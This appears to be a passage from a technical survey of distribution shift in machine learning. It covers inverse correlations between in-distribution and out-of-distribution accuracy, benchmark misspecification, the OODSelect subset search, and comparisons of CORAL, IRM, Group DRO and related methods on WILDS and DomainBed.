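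The product of two gradients is large when both classifiers respond to the same features in the same direction, so minimizing the sum makes the classifiers respond differently. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This method added about 24,000 classifiers.

Teney and colleagues plotted the results for each of the ten networks separately. The ordinary classifiers covered a narrow range of ID accuracy, but for nearly every network, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose among classifiers from different stages of training. The diverse classifiers covered a much wider range. Their OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so the most accurate classifier for the new hospital was not the most accurate one on familiar patches.

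The falling lines disappeared when Teney and colleagues replotted the same data using only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one plot. The result was a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Fixing the length of training removes much of the variation that reveals the trade-off, and mixing the networks obscures what remains because their OOD accuracies differ for other reasons.

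Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies sampled too narrow a set of models. Researchers often try many architectures, but different architectures can learn much the same thing. Many studies also keep only the version of each model with the highest ID accuracy, which discards versions with lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy. The Spawrious benchmark paper reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, but it had tuned every method to 98% to 99% ID accuracy.

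Teney and colleagues then tested five more datasets with standard training and several common variations on it, measuring accuracy after every training pass. They found inverse correlations of varying strength on four of the five. The trade-off was clear on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird, and on a dataset of arXiv papers from different years. In both, the training stage with the highest ID accuracy was a poor choice for OOD data. These experiments didn't use the diversity penalty, so it can't be the only cause of inverse correlations.

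Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how common the pattern is. On the tumour data, the downward trend for ordinary classifiers is sometimes visible only in an enlarged plot, and the diverse classifiers come from settings chosen to produce a wide range of ID accuracy. The trade-off also isn't inherent in the task, since methods that build in extra knowledge about the task have exceeded both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in these experiments.

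### A falling line from two features

A small example is enough to produce a falling line. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and give the model two features:

$$x_1=y+\varepsilon_1,\qquad x_2=s\,y+\varepsilon_2,$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent noise from a standard bell curve. The first feature is stable. The second is spurious, because the strength $s$ of its link to the label is 1 in the training data but can differ elsewhere. A classifier predicts the sign of $x_1+w\,x_2$, where $w$ is the weight it gives to the spurious feature. For a positive example, this sum has mean $1+sw$ and variance $1+w^2$, so

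$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+s\,w}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of $z$. Negative examples give the same result.

| Weight on spurious feature | ID accuracy ($s=1$) | OOD, link reversed ($s=-1$) | OOD, link halved ($s=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 67.3% | 86.8% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 50.0% | 85.6% |

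Standard training would choose a weight of 1 because this gives the highest ID accuracy. If the link reverses, that classifier is no better than guessing, and OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises across the three classifiers. If the link is only half as strong, the classifiers that use the spurious feature still do better than the one that ignores it. Weights of 0 and 1 perform equally well when $(1+s)/\sqrt2=1$, or $s\approx0.41$, so the spurious feature must lose about 59% of its strength before ignoring it is better than giving it a weight of 1.

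Teney and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression. If the noise in the spurious features changes enough between the two distributions, adding another spurious feature lowers the loss on ID data and raises it on OOD data.

A reversed link is an extreme case of what *OoD Bench Quantifying and Understanding Two Dimensions of Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022) calls correlation shift, as opposed to diversity shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) defines diversity shift as test data coming from a part of the input space that was absent from training, while the process that generates the data stays the same. A new hospital with a green stain that no training hospital used would be an example. The paper defines correlation shift as a change or reversal of spurious correlations in the training data. This would happen if the new hospital used familiar stains, but dark patches were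 mostly healthy there after being mostly tumour in the training data.

Colored MNIST is a standard artificial example of correlation shift. Its handwritten digits are coloured red or green so that colour predicts the label in the training data, and the correlation reverses in the test data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports results for a version with three domains, in which the correlations between colour and label are +90%, +80% and −90%. The baseline methods had high accuracy on the first two domains and poor accuracy on the third. Adding a domain with a correlation of +70% didn't solve the problem, but adding one with −80% brought accuracy on the worst domain much closer to accuracy on the others. So the number of training domains can matter less than whether the correlation reverses in any of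 them.

### Noisy labels can tilt the line

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed on two image datasets, in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, that incorrect labels can also produce a falling line. In their version of Colored MNIST, networks had to tell whether a digit was below 5. Colour was weakly linked to the answer, and some training labels were wrong. They trained each network until it fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The OOD test data had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and answer. Networks with higher ID accuracy had higher OOD accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but lower OOD accuracy when many were.

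The second experiment used a version of the FMoW satellite images in which the region was a spurious cue to the label. Sanyal and colleagues added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and trained more than 400 networks:

| Training labels | Did the networks fit every label? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without added noise | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy | No (early stopping, stronger regularization or smaller networks) | Positive, but weaker |

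The falling line therefore required both noisy labels and networks that memorized them. Sanyal and colleagues also present evidence that the spurious cue was necessary.

They explain the effect with a linear classifier that has a few signal features, which determine the label, and many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. A wrong label contradicts the signal, so a classifier can fit it only by putting weight on nuisance features. This may do little harm on familiar data. But a shift that moves many nuisance features in an unfavourable direction can add up to a large error. Their theorem applies under three conditions:

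- The classifier gives each nuisance feature it uses a weight of at least $\tau$ and at most $M$.
- On average, the shift moves these features against the classifier's weights, by at least $\gamma$ per unit of weight.
- The classifier's scores are not so high that the shift can't overturn them.

If the classifier uses $k$ nuisance features, its highest score is $C$ and the shift has random variation $\sigma$, then the probability that the shift turns a positive prediction into a negative one is at least

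$$1-e^{-\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

Suppose every weight is 0.1, the average shift is 0.5, the random variation is 1 and the highest score is 2. The theorem then guarantees that at least 22% of positive predictions flip with 50 nuisance features, and at least 99% with 100.

More training data can widen the gap between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, larger training sets always raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy when some labels were wrong. At the same error rate, a larger set contains more wrong labels, and the classifier used more nuisance features to fit them.

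The noise in the satellite experiment was extreme, and Sanyal and colleagues added the regional cue deliberately. The results show that such conditions can stop accuracy on new data from rising with accuracy on familiar data, but not how often this happens in ordinary datasets. They also suggest that, as a simple precaution, a team with unreliable labels could stop training before the network memorizes them.

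### Do popular benchmarks test reliance on spurious features?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that accuracy on the line shows a flaw in the test sets. If the spurious correlations in the training data also hold in the test data, a model that relies on them will do well, and the test can't reveal that reliance. They call such a benchmark misspecified for measuring robustness to spurious correlations. Many other researchers have taken accuracy on the line to mean that spurious correlations rarely do harm in practice.

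Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, that the spurious correlation must either reverse or become weak enough relative to the noise. In the two-feature example, the shift exposes the standard classifier only if $s$ falls below about 0.41. On a test set with $s=0.5$, that classifier would still benefit from using the spurious feature, even though the feature had lost half its strength. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues also prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold. Benchmark builders can therefore train a range of models and plot ID against OOD accuracy. A tight rising line suggests that the shift doesn't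 meet the conditions.

The team applied this check to datasets from WILDS and DomainBed. Most failed because they showed accuracy on the line. Colored MNIST passes by design because its correlation reverses. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) singles out CivilComments among datasets of real text, where the team found that spurious correlations are also a concern.

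Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions when creating new benchmarks. A pandemic, for example, can abruptly change who visits a hospital and why, which may break long-standing correlations. Stanford HAI gives an example of the kind of failure a benchmark should catch. Researchers trained a model to recognize a collapsed lung on X-rays, but many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would still score well on X-rays from another hospital where most patients with a collapsed lung already have tubes, but it would miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

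A rising line between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data shows that the conditions for failure don't hold, but a scatter without one doesn't prove that they do, because it can have other causes. The spread at the Camelyon17 test hospital could come from a reversed correlation, a stain unlike any in the training data, or the similarity of patches within a slide. To confirm a reversed correlation, a benchmark builder would need to identify the spurious feature and check that its link to the label had changed.

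### Searching for images on which better models do worse

A rising line over a whole test set can also hide a falling line within part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for such parts:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and measure each one's ID accuracy.
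2. Record which OOD examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a subset size $K$ and look for the $K$ examples on which ID and OOD accuracy have the lowest correlation across models.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. OODSelect therefore gives each example $j$ a weight $v_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimize

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\,v}\big)+\lambda\Big(K-\sum_j v_j\Big)^2.$$

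The first term is the correlation between the models' ID accuracy and their weighted OOD accuracy, both on the probit scale. The second term keeps the subset's size close to $K$.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as an inverse trend. The table gives the largest subset with such a trend in each dataset:

| OOD data | Models | Examples | Largest inverse subset | Share of examples |
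|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any abnormality or none | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, everyday objects from another photo collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, a new camera trap | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
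| PACS, sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On some subsets of the data, models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy tend to have lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Only the chest X-rays have such a subset that covers more than half the data. Over all the X-rays, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.85, but on a subset of 30,000 it was −0.99. For CivilComments, the correlation was 0.98 overall and −0.96 on a subset of 25,000 comments.

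In the tumour results, the correlation across all of hospital 4 was 0.99, whereas Miller and colleagues found no clear trend at their test hospital. Hospitals 4 and 5 appear, from their numbers of patches, to be two that WILDS normally uses for training. The two studies therefore differ in both hospitals and models, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

### How much of this comes from the search?

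An algorithm that looks for a negative correlation among an enormous number of subsets could find one by chance. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues ran several checks against this:

- They chose each subset using 60% of the models, tuned the method on another 20%, and reported correlations for the remaining 20%.
- They repeated the X-ray analysis with unrelated architectures in the two groups, for example ResNets for choosing the subset and vision transformers for testing it. The inverse trend weakened but didn't disappear.
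- They compared the results with random subsets, which nearly always had a positive correlation.
- They selected the examples that models misclassified most often. These usually had a correlation near zero, which suggests that OODSelect doesn't simply pick difficult images.
- They repeated the analysis with rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models and so limits the influence of a few extreme ones.

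The held-out models are strong evidence that the subsets aren't accidents of particular training runs, but some of the other checks are less convincing. At hospital 5, the 60,000-patch subset has an ordinary correlation of −0.62 but a rank correlation of +0.28, so a few unusual models may account for the inverse trend. Difficult images can also produce inverse trends without OODSelect, as in the 7,500 most misclassified X-rays, where the correlation was −0.44.

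OODSelect uses separate groups of models to choose and test each subset, but it uses the same images for both steps, so the results don't show that the pattern would hold for new X-rays. Showing this would require a rule for identifying in advance which X-rays follow the pattern, and a test of that rule on new images.

A large subset can also show an inverse trend when better models do worse on only a few of its images. Suppose that, of 100 images, a better model gets 20 right that a weaker model gets wrong, and gets 8 wrong that the weaker one gets right. The two agree on the other 72, so the better model leads by 12 points. Without 13 of the 20 images that favour it, the better model is behind on the remaining 87, even though it does worse than the weaker model on only 8 of them. So the 77% figure for chest X-rays doesn't mean that better models did worse on most X-rays.

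Some of the images that favour weaker models could have wrong labels. A better model is more likely to predict the true class, which the scoring then counts as an error. Testing the most misclassified images doesn't rule this out, because the weaker models may still match many of the wrong labels.

The subsets would be more useful if we knew what their members have in common. For the X-rays, medical records provide some clues. The proportion with no abnormality was almost the same in the subset (39%) as in the full set (38%), so a different mix of labels doesn't explain the inverse trend. The subset did differ in patients' sex and race, in how often a group of lung-lining conditions appeared (68%, against 61% in the full set), and in how often medical devices were visible. The difference in devices fits the chest-tube example, but differences in proportions don't show which cue misled the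 models.

In the camera-trap data, the selected subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded images tended to show bobcats in daylight at the centre of the frame. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also asked AI models to describe how the two groups differed, but the descriptions weren't reliable. Nobody has a comparable description of the tumour patches.

### The case for test sets that follow the line

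Whether a test set is misspecified depends on its purpose. Salaudeen and his co-authors want to know whether a training method can make a model ignore spurious features, so they need data on which relying on those features produces errors. A team that wants to use a satellite-image model next year needs test images that resemble next year's. If accuracy on those images tracks ID accuracy, as it does for FMoW, the team can choose a model by its ID accuracy even if the model relies on features that could fail elsewhere.

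Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue that a correlation that holds across a whole OOD dataset can still harm particular groups, though they acknowledge the view that such a correlation isn't really spurious. For example, if occupation is linked to gender in both the training and the test data, a model that relies on that link scores well on average but does badly for people who don't fit the pattern.

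Evidence from tabular data gives some support to the opposite view. Nastl and Hardt compared models that used only features thought to cause the outcome with models that used every available feature. In theory, causal relationships should be more stable across domains, but the models with every feature consistently did better in new domains. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the datasets with the largest differences. They found that many supposedly causal features, such as place of birth in a dataset on income, had some of the least stable relationships with the outcome, while the relationships for many of the other features had hardly changed.

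Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the study doesn't refute the theory, because unrecorded causes can make a causal feature's relationship with the outcome unstable. In their simulation, the model that used every feature did better when the non-causal relationships stayed the same and worse when they reversed. But they agree that non-causal features can be useful. For example, symptoms don't cause an illness, but a model that ignored them would lose a lot of information. In the natural shifts that Nastl and Hardt studied, discarding non-causal features reduced accuracy.

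Restricting benchmarks to datasets without a line would also create a selection bias, much like the one in WILDS. Researchers would learn how methods perform when spurious correlations break, but not how often that happens. In the two-feature example, the standard classifier scores 92.1% if the link holds and 50% if it reverses, while the classifier that ignores the spurious feature scores 84.1% either way. The standard classifier would therefore be more accurate on average if the link reversed in fewer than about 19% of deployments and held in the rest. A hospital might still prefer the classifier that ignores the spurious feature, because it can't know in advance whether the link will reverse there.

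## Do training methods designed for shift reduce the drop?

Standard training (ERM) pools the examples from all the training domains and ignores which hospital or camera each one came from. Researchers have proposed many methods that use this information, but in large comparisons most of them show little or no gain over ERM on new domains. The gains are much larger when the goal is to improve accuracy on a group that already appears in the training data but on which ERM does poorly.

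Most comparisons include CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, which are based on different assumptions about what a new domain will share with the old ones.

### CORAL: the same feature statistics in every domain

A network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and a final layer turns the features into a prediction. CORAL (correlation alignment) favours features with the same statistics in every domain. In the tumour data, a feature that measures how purple a patch is would have a different average at each hospital, so CORAL would discourage it.

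Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, designed the method for domain adaptation, with labelled data from a source domain $S$ and unlabelled data from a target domain $T$. Their penalty compares the covariance matrices $C_S$ and $C_T$, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_S-C_T\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. For domain generalization, researchers compare the training domains with each other and also match the average features $\mu_d$. Leaving out scaling constants, the objective is

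$$\min_f\ \sum_d \hat R_d(f)+\lambda\sum_{d<d'}\Big(\|\mu_d-\mu_{d'}\|^2+\|C_d-C_{d'}\|_F^2\Big).$$

Here $\hat R_d$ is the average loss in domain $d$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty would be useless alone, because a network could minimize it by giving every image the same features. Sun and Saenko's method raised average accuracy in the target domain from 70.1% to 72.1% on photographs of 31 kinds of office objects from three sources.

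### IRM: one classifier that is best in every domain

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of classifying photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a network can learn to classify the landscape and then fail on a cow at the beach. But if 80% of the cows are on pasture in one country and 90% in another, the link between landscape and animal varies across the training domains, while the link between shape and animal stays the same.

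Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features $\Phi$ such that a single classifier $w$ is the best possible one in every training domain:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_d \hat R_d(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}\hat R_d(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } d.$$

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a regression in which $x_1$ causes $y$ and $y$ causes $x_2$:

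$$x_1=\varepsilon_1,\qquad y=x_1+\varepsilon_2,\qquad x_2=y+\varepsilon_3.$$

The noise terms $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ have variance 10 in one domain and 20 in another, and $\varepsilon_3$ always has variance 1. The best prediction from both inputs is $0.09x_1+0.91x_2$ in one domain and $0.05x_1+0.95x_2$ in the other. The best prediction from $x_1$ alone is $x_1$ in both, so IRM would use only $x_1$. ERM would rely mostly on $x_2$ and could be badly wrong in a domain where $x_2$ no longer follows $y$. The variance of $x_1$ differs between the domains, so CORAL's penalty discourages using $x_1$, the only input with a stable relation to $y$.

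IRM's constraint is hard to enforce in a large network, because checking it means solving one optimization problem inside another. The practical version multiplies the model's output by a dummy number $w$, fixed at 1, and adds a penalty if changing $w$ would lower the loss in some domain:

$$\min_f\ \sum_d\left[\hat R_d(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\hat R_d(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

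If the outputs are too large for one domain and too small for another, no single rescaling suits both, and the penalty pushes the network towards other features.

### Group DRO: the lowest loss on the worst group

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss:

$$\min_f\max_g\hat R_g(f)=\min_f\max_q\sum_g q_g\hat R_g(f).$$

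The weights $q_g$ can't be negative and add up to 1. The two forms are equal because a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, alternate between updating the weights and updating the network. With step size $\eta$, the weight update is

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta\hat R_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta\hat R_h}}.$$

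Suppose group A has a loss of 0.2 and group B a loss of 1.2, both weights start at 0.5, and $\eta=0.5$. The update multiplies A's weight by $e^{0.1}=1.105$ and B's by $e^{0.6}=1.822$, which gives 0.553 and 0.911. Dividing by their sum gives 0.38 and 0.62. The network then takes a training step on $0.38\hat R_A+0.62\hat R_B$, so group B counts for more than before. If the losses stayed the same, the next update would give 0.27 and 0.73. (A step size of 0.5 makes the effect easy to see. With the usual 0.01, the first update would raise B's weight only to 0.5025.)

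This does little for a network that fits its training data perfectly, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and there is nothing to reweight. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO needs early stopping or an unusually strong penalty on large weights. They tested it on three datasets with a false cue: Waterbirds (the background), CelebA (gender, in predicting hair colour from photographs of celebrities) and MultiNLI (words such as "never", in judging whether two sentences contradict each other). The table gives worst-group accuracy:

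| Dataset | ERM, full training | Group DRO, full training | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

When a network trained with ERM can't fit every training example, it fits the small groups poorly, such as waterbirds on land, which make up 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. With early stopping, Group DRO's average accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower than ERM's.

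Sampling every group equally often achieves much of Group DRO's gain on images. In a separate comparison with more tuning, equal sampling raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 88.0%, and Group DRO reached 91.4%. On MultiNLI, however, equal sampling lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, while Group DRO raised it to 77.7%. Equal sampling fixes the group weights in advance, whereas Group DRO adjusts them during training according to how hard each group is.

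### The WILDS comparison

Koh and colleagues tested all three methods on WILDS. The scores are for the OOD test sets, in each dataset's own metric:

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
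| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Outside CivilComments, the only improvement over ERM was CORAL's 1.8-point gain on iWildCam. IRM scored roughly half as high as ERM on iWildCam and almost three-quarters lower on the cell images. Koh and colleagues suspect that the usual estimate of IRM's penalty is biased when a domain has few examples, as many cameras do, but they didn't confirm this.

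The comparison somewhat favours ERM. Koh and colleagues tuned settings such as the learning rate for ERM and reused them for the other methods, adjusting only the penalty strengths of CORAL and IRM. Better tuning of the other methods might have reduced some of their losses.

On CivilComments, the training data included the group with the lowest accuracy, so the methods could give it more weight. Nearly all the gain comes from this reweighting, since balancing toxic and harmless comments alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 69.2%. CORAL and IRM also seem to help, but Koh and colleagues' versions sample every group equally often, and that sampling without either penalty gave 66.2%.

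Reweighting can't reduce the drop in the same way at a new hospital. Group DRO can change how much each of the three training hospitals counts, but no weighting of them reproduces the new hospital's stains. Reweighting also fails on the FMoW satellite images, though the reason is less obvious because Africa, the worst region, is in the training data. Models were already accurate on African images from the training years, so the training loss doesn't show that Africa will need more weight later.

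### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reached a similar conclusion with DomainBed a few months before WILDS. The first version of DomainBed compares nine methods, including ERM, on seven image datasets. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

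They chose among the 20 combinations by three different rules:

- Familiar domains: the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains.
- Leave one domain out: train without one of the training domains, test on it, repeat for each training domain, and choose the settings with the highest average. Then retrain on all of them.
- Test domain: the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the hidden domain. A real developer would not have these, so the rule only shows what better selection might achieve.

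| Method | Familiar domains | Leave one domain out | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

These are averages over the seven datasets. Under every rule, none of the eight alternatives beat ERM by more than one point.

ERM also beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz could find for four of the datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. They credit a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, though pretrained weights may matter as well. Some of the earlier methods might also improve with the same care, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't dismiss them. But when a new method beats a poorly tuned ERM, it may be ahead because of the difference in tuning.

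### Why a method needs a rule for choosing its settings

Every method has settings, such as $\lambda$, that someone must choose without labels from the new domain. Colored MNIST shows how much can depend on this choice. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected on the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. When they selected on familiar domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%, close to guessing. IRM could produce a better model, but accuracy on the training domains didn't identify it. (Colored MNIST is built to reverse a spurious correlation, so the result also fits the argument that benchmarks without such a reversal are misspecified and favour ERM.)

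Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a method without a selection rule as incomplete. Choosing $\lambda$ requires an assumption about how the new domain will resemble the old ones, which is the problem the method is supposed to solve. If a paper doesn't report how the settings were chosen, the choice may have relied on the test data.

DomainBed's results favour validation data from familiar domains and those of WILDS slightly favour data from new ones, but they conflict less than they seem to because each difference comes largely from one dataset. On DomainBed, ERM averages 3.2 points higher with validation data from familiar domains, mostly because of Colored MNIST. Over the other six datasets, it averages 69.5% with data from familiar domains and 68.7% with data from new ones. On WILDS, the choice mattered much only for the tumour data, where results vary a lot between runs.

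WILDS has separate validation domains, so every candidate model trains on the full training set, while the leave-one-out rule removes a domain from training each time. A dataset with four domains, such as PACS, has three for training once one is hidden, so the rule picks settings that work well with two. Setting aside 32 cameras out of 323 removes a much smaller share of the domains. A developer with many domains can reasonably reserve some for validation, while one with three or four may do better with held-out data from all of them.

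Using labelled data from the new domain to select a model can improve accuracy more than changing the training method. On Terra Incognita, a camera-trap dataset, standard training by empirical risk minimization (ERM) scored 47.2% when the model was selected on the training domains and 52.7% when it was selected on the test domain. The best alternative to ERM scored 49.3% when selected on the training domains.

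### Adding unlabelled data

A new hospital can often supply slides long before pathologists have labelled them. WILDS 2.0, which *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) introduced, adds such data to eight datasets. The paper tests three families of methods:

- Domain-invariant methods, like CORAL, match the features of labelled and unlabelled examples.
- Self-training methods let a model label the new examples and then train it on those labels.
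- Self-supervised methods first learn from the inputs alone, for example by predicting hidden words, and then train on the labelled examples.

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* reports that methods using unlabelled data had "limited" success on WILDS. This is stronger evidence against feature matching than the original WILDS comparison, because methods like CORAL were designed to use unlabelled data from the target domain, which the original comparison did not give them.

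Self-training may struggle because it could reinforce a model's errors. A tumour classifier that is about 70% accurate at a new hospital, for example, would mislabel roughly three in ten patches. Feature matching can change the source of the accuracy loss without reducing it, as DANN did on the satellite images.

### Retraining only the last layer

For spurious correlations, it may not be necessary to change how the whole network trains. Last-layer retraining has three steps:

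1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Freeze everything except the final layer.
3. Refit that layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group.

With the features $\Phi$ fixed and $G$ groups, the last step solves

$$\min_w\ \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\hat R_g(w\circ\Phi).$$

Retraining only the final layer takes little compute, because the network has to compute each example's features only once. It also needs far fewer balanced examples than training the whole network. A fully balanced subset of the Waterbirds training data has at most $4\times56=224$ images, which is very few for training a whole network but may be enough for a well-regularized final layer.

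In Yang and colleagues' SubpopBench experiment, this kind of refitting helped with spurious correlations and class imbalance but not with rare or missing attributes, so it is unlikely to help with a stain that is absent from the training data.

In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) tested a closely related method, which trains a new final layer on the frozen features of a pretrained network. They resampled existing datasets to make hundreds of small yes-or-no tasks that varied in size and in their mix of covariate shift, label shift and spurious correlation. The table gives the average error on the worst group, so lower is better. The MetaShift tasks involve cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors.

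| Method | CelebA tasks | MetaShift tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.8% | 47.1% |
| Group DRO | 52.5% | 45.0% |
| Repeat examples from small groups | 52.4% | 45.1% |
| Discard examples from large groups | 49.8% | 40.1% |
| Require a wider margin for small groups | 53.1% | 40.5% |
| Method predicted from the dataset's properties | 47.7% | 39.0% |
| Best method for each task, known afterwards | 44.9% | 36.4% |

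Discarding data was the best single method on both sets of tasks, but the last row shows that other methods were better on many individual tasks. Jiang and Teney therefore trained a small network to choose a method from properties such as the number of examples and the strength of each shift. The network learned only from CelebA tasks, but it also beat each method used alone on MetaShift. Its choices suggest that discarding data works well for severe shifts unless the dataset is too small, in which case a wider margin is better. They also suggest that ERM or repeating examples is enough for mild shifts.

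The gains over the best single method are only 1 to 2 points, and the selector normally needs a group label for each training example. Jiang and Teney leave tests on real shifts such as those in WILDS to future work.

### Methods in 2025 and 2026

Dong and colleagues repeated the DomainBed comparison in 2026 for tasks that combine several kinds of input. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, compares ERM with eight specialized methods. They searched the same way for each method's settings, chose among them using familiar domains, and trained 7,402 networks in all. The last column of the table shows the share of the gap closed by the best method, where the gap is the difference between ERM and a model trained on the test domain.

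| Task | ERM | Best specialized method | Trained on the test domain | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens (video, sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 71.1% | 45% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons (video, sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 92.8% | 8% |
| Motor faults (vibration, sound) | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% | 28% |
| Positive or negative opinion (video, sound, text) | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% | 10% |

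These shares are optimistic because they use the method that turned out best on each test. MBCD, the best method on the kitchen test, did worse than ERM on the motor-fault and opinion tests.

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which seems a little harsh. Three of the eight methods (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten combinations of dataset and inputs, and MOOSA's lead over the four tasks in the table averages 3.8 points. No DomainBed method had such a consistent advantage. MOOSA adds exercises to training, such as predicting one kind of input from another, and adjusts the balance between inputs. These changes might improve accuracy on familiar and new domains alike without making the model more robust to shift. Dong also led the development of MOOSA, although the benchmark treats all the methods alike.

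More varied training data helped more than any of these methods. When trained on video and sound from one kitchen, ERM averaged 51.3% in the other kitchens and the best specialized method averaged 57.0%. ERM trained on data from two kitchens reached 59.8%, though some of that gain may come from having more data overall.

The rankings also changed when the researchers degraded the inputs. Blurring the video lowered accuracy on the people, animals and cartoons by 8 to 13 points, and SimMMDG fell from second on clean data to seventh.

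Recent results on single datasets are just as uneven. The method in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* helped much more on the tumour data than on iWildCam. Henriksen and colleagues had the clearest success, by penalising a model for giving different outputs when the same tissue is scanned on different scanners. Because the tissue is the same, any difference between the scanners' images is known to be irrelevant to the diagnosis, so a method can remove it without discarding information about the disease. CORAL can't rely on this because it has to compare whole hospitals, whose patients may differ.

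## Does large-scale pretraining reduce the drop?

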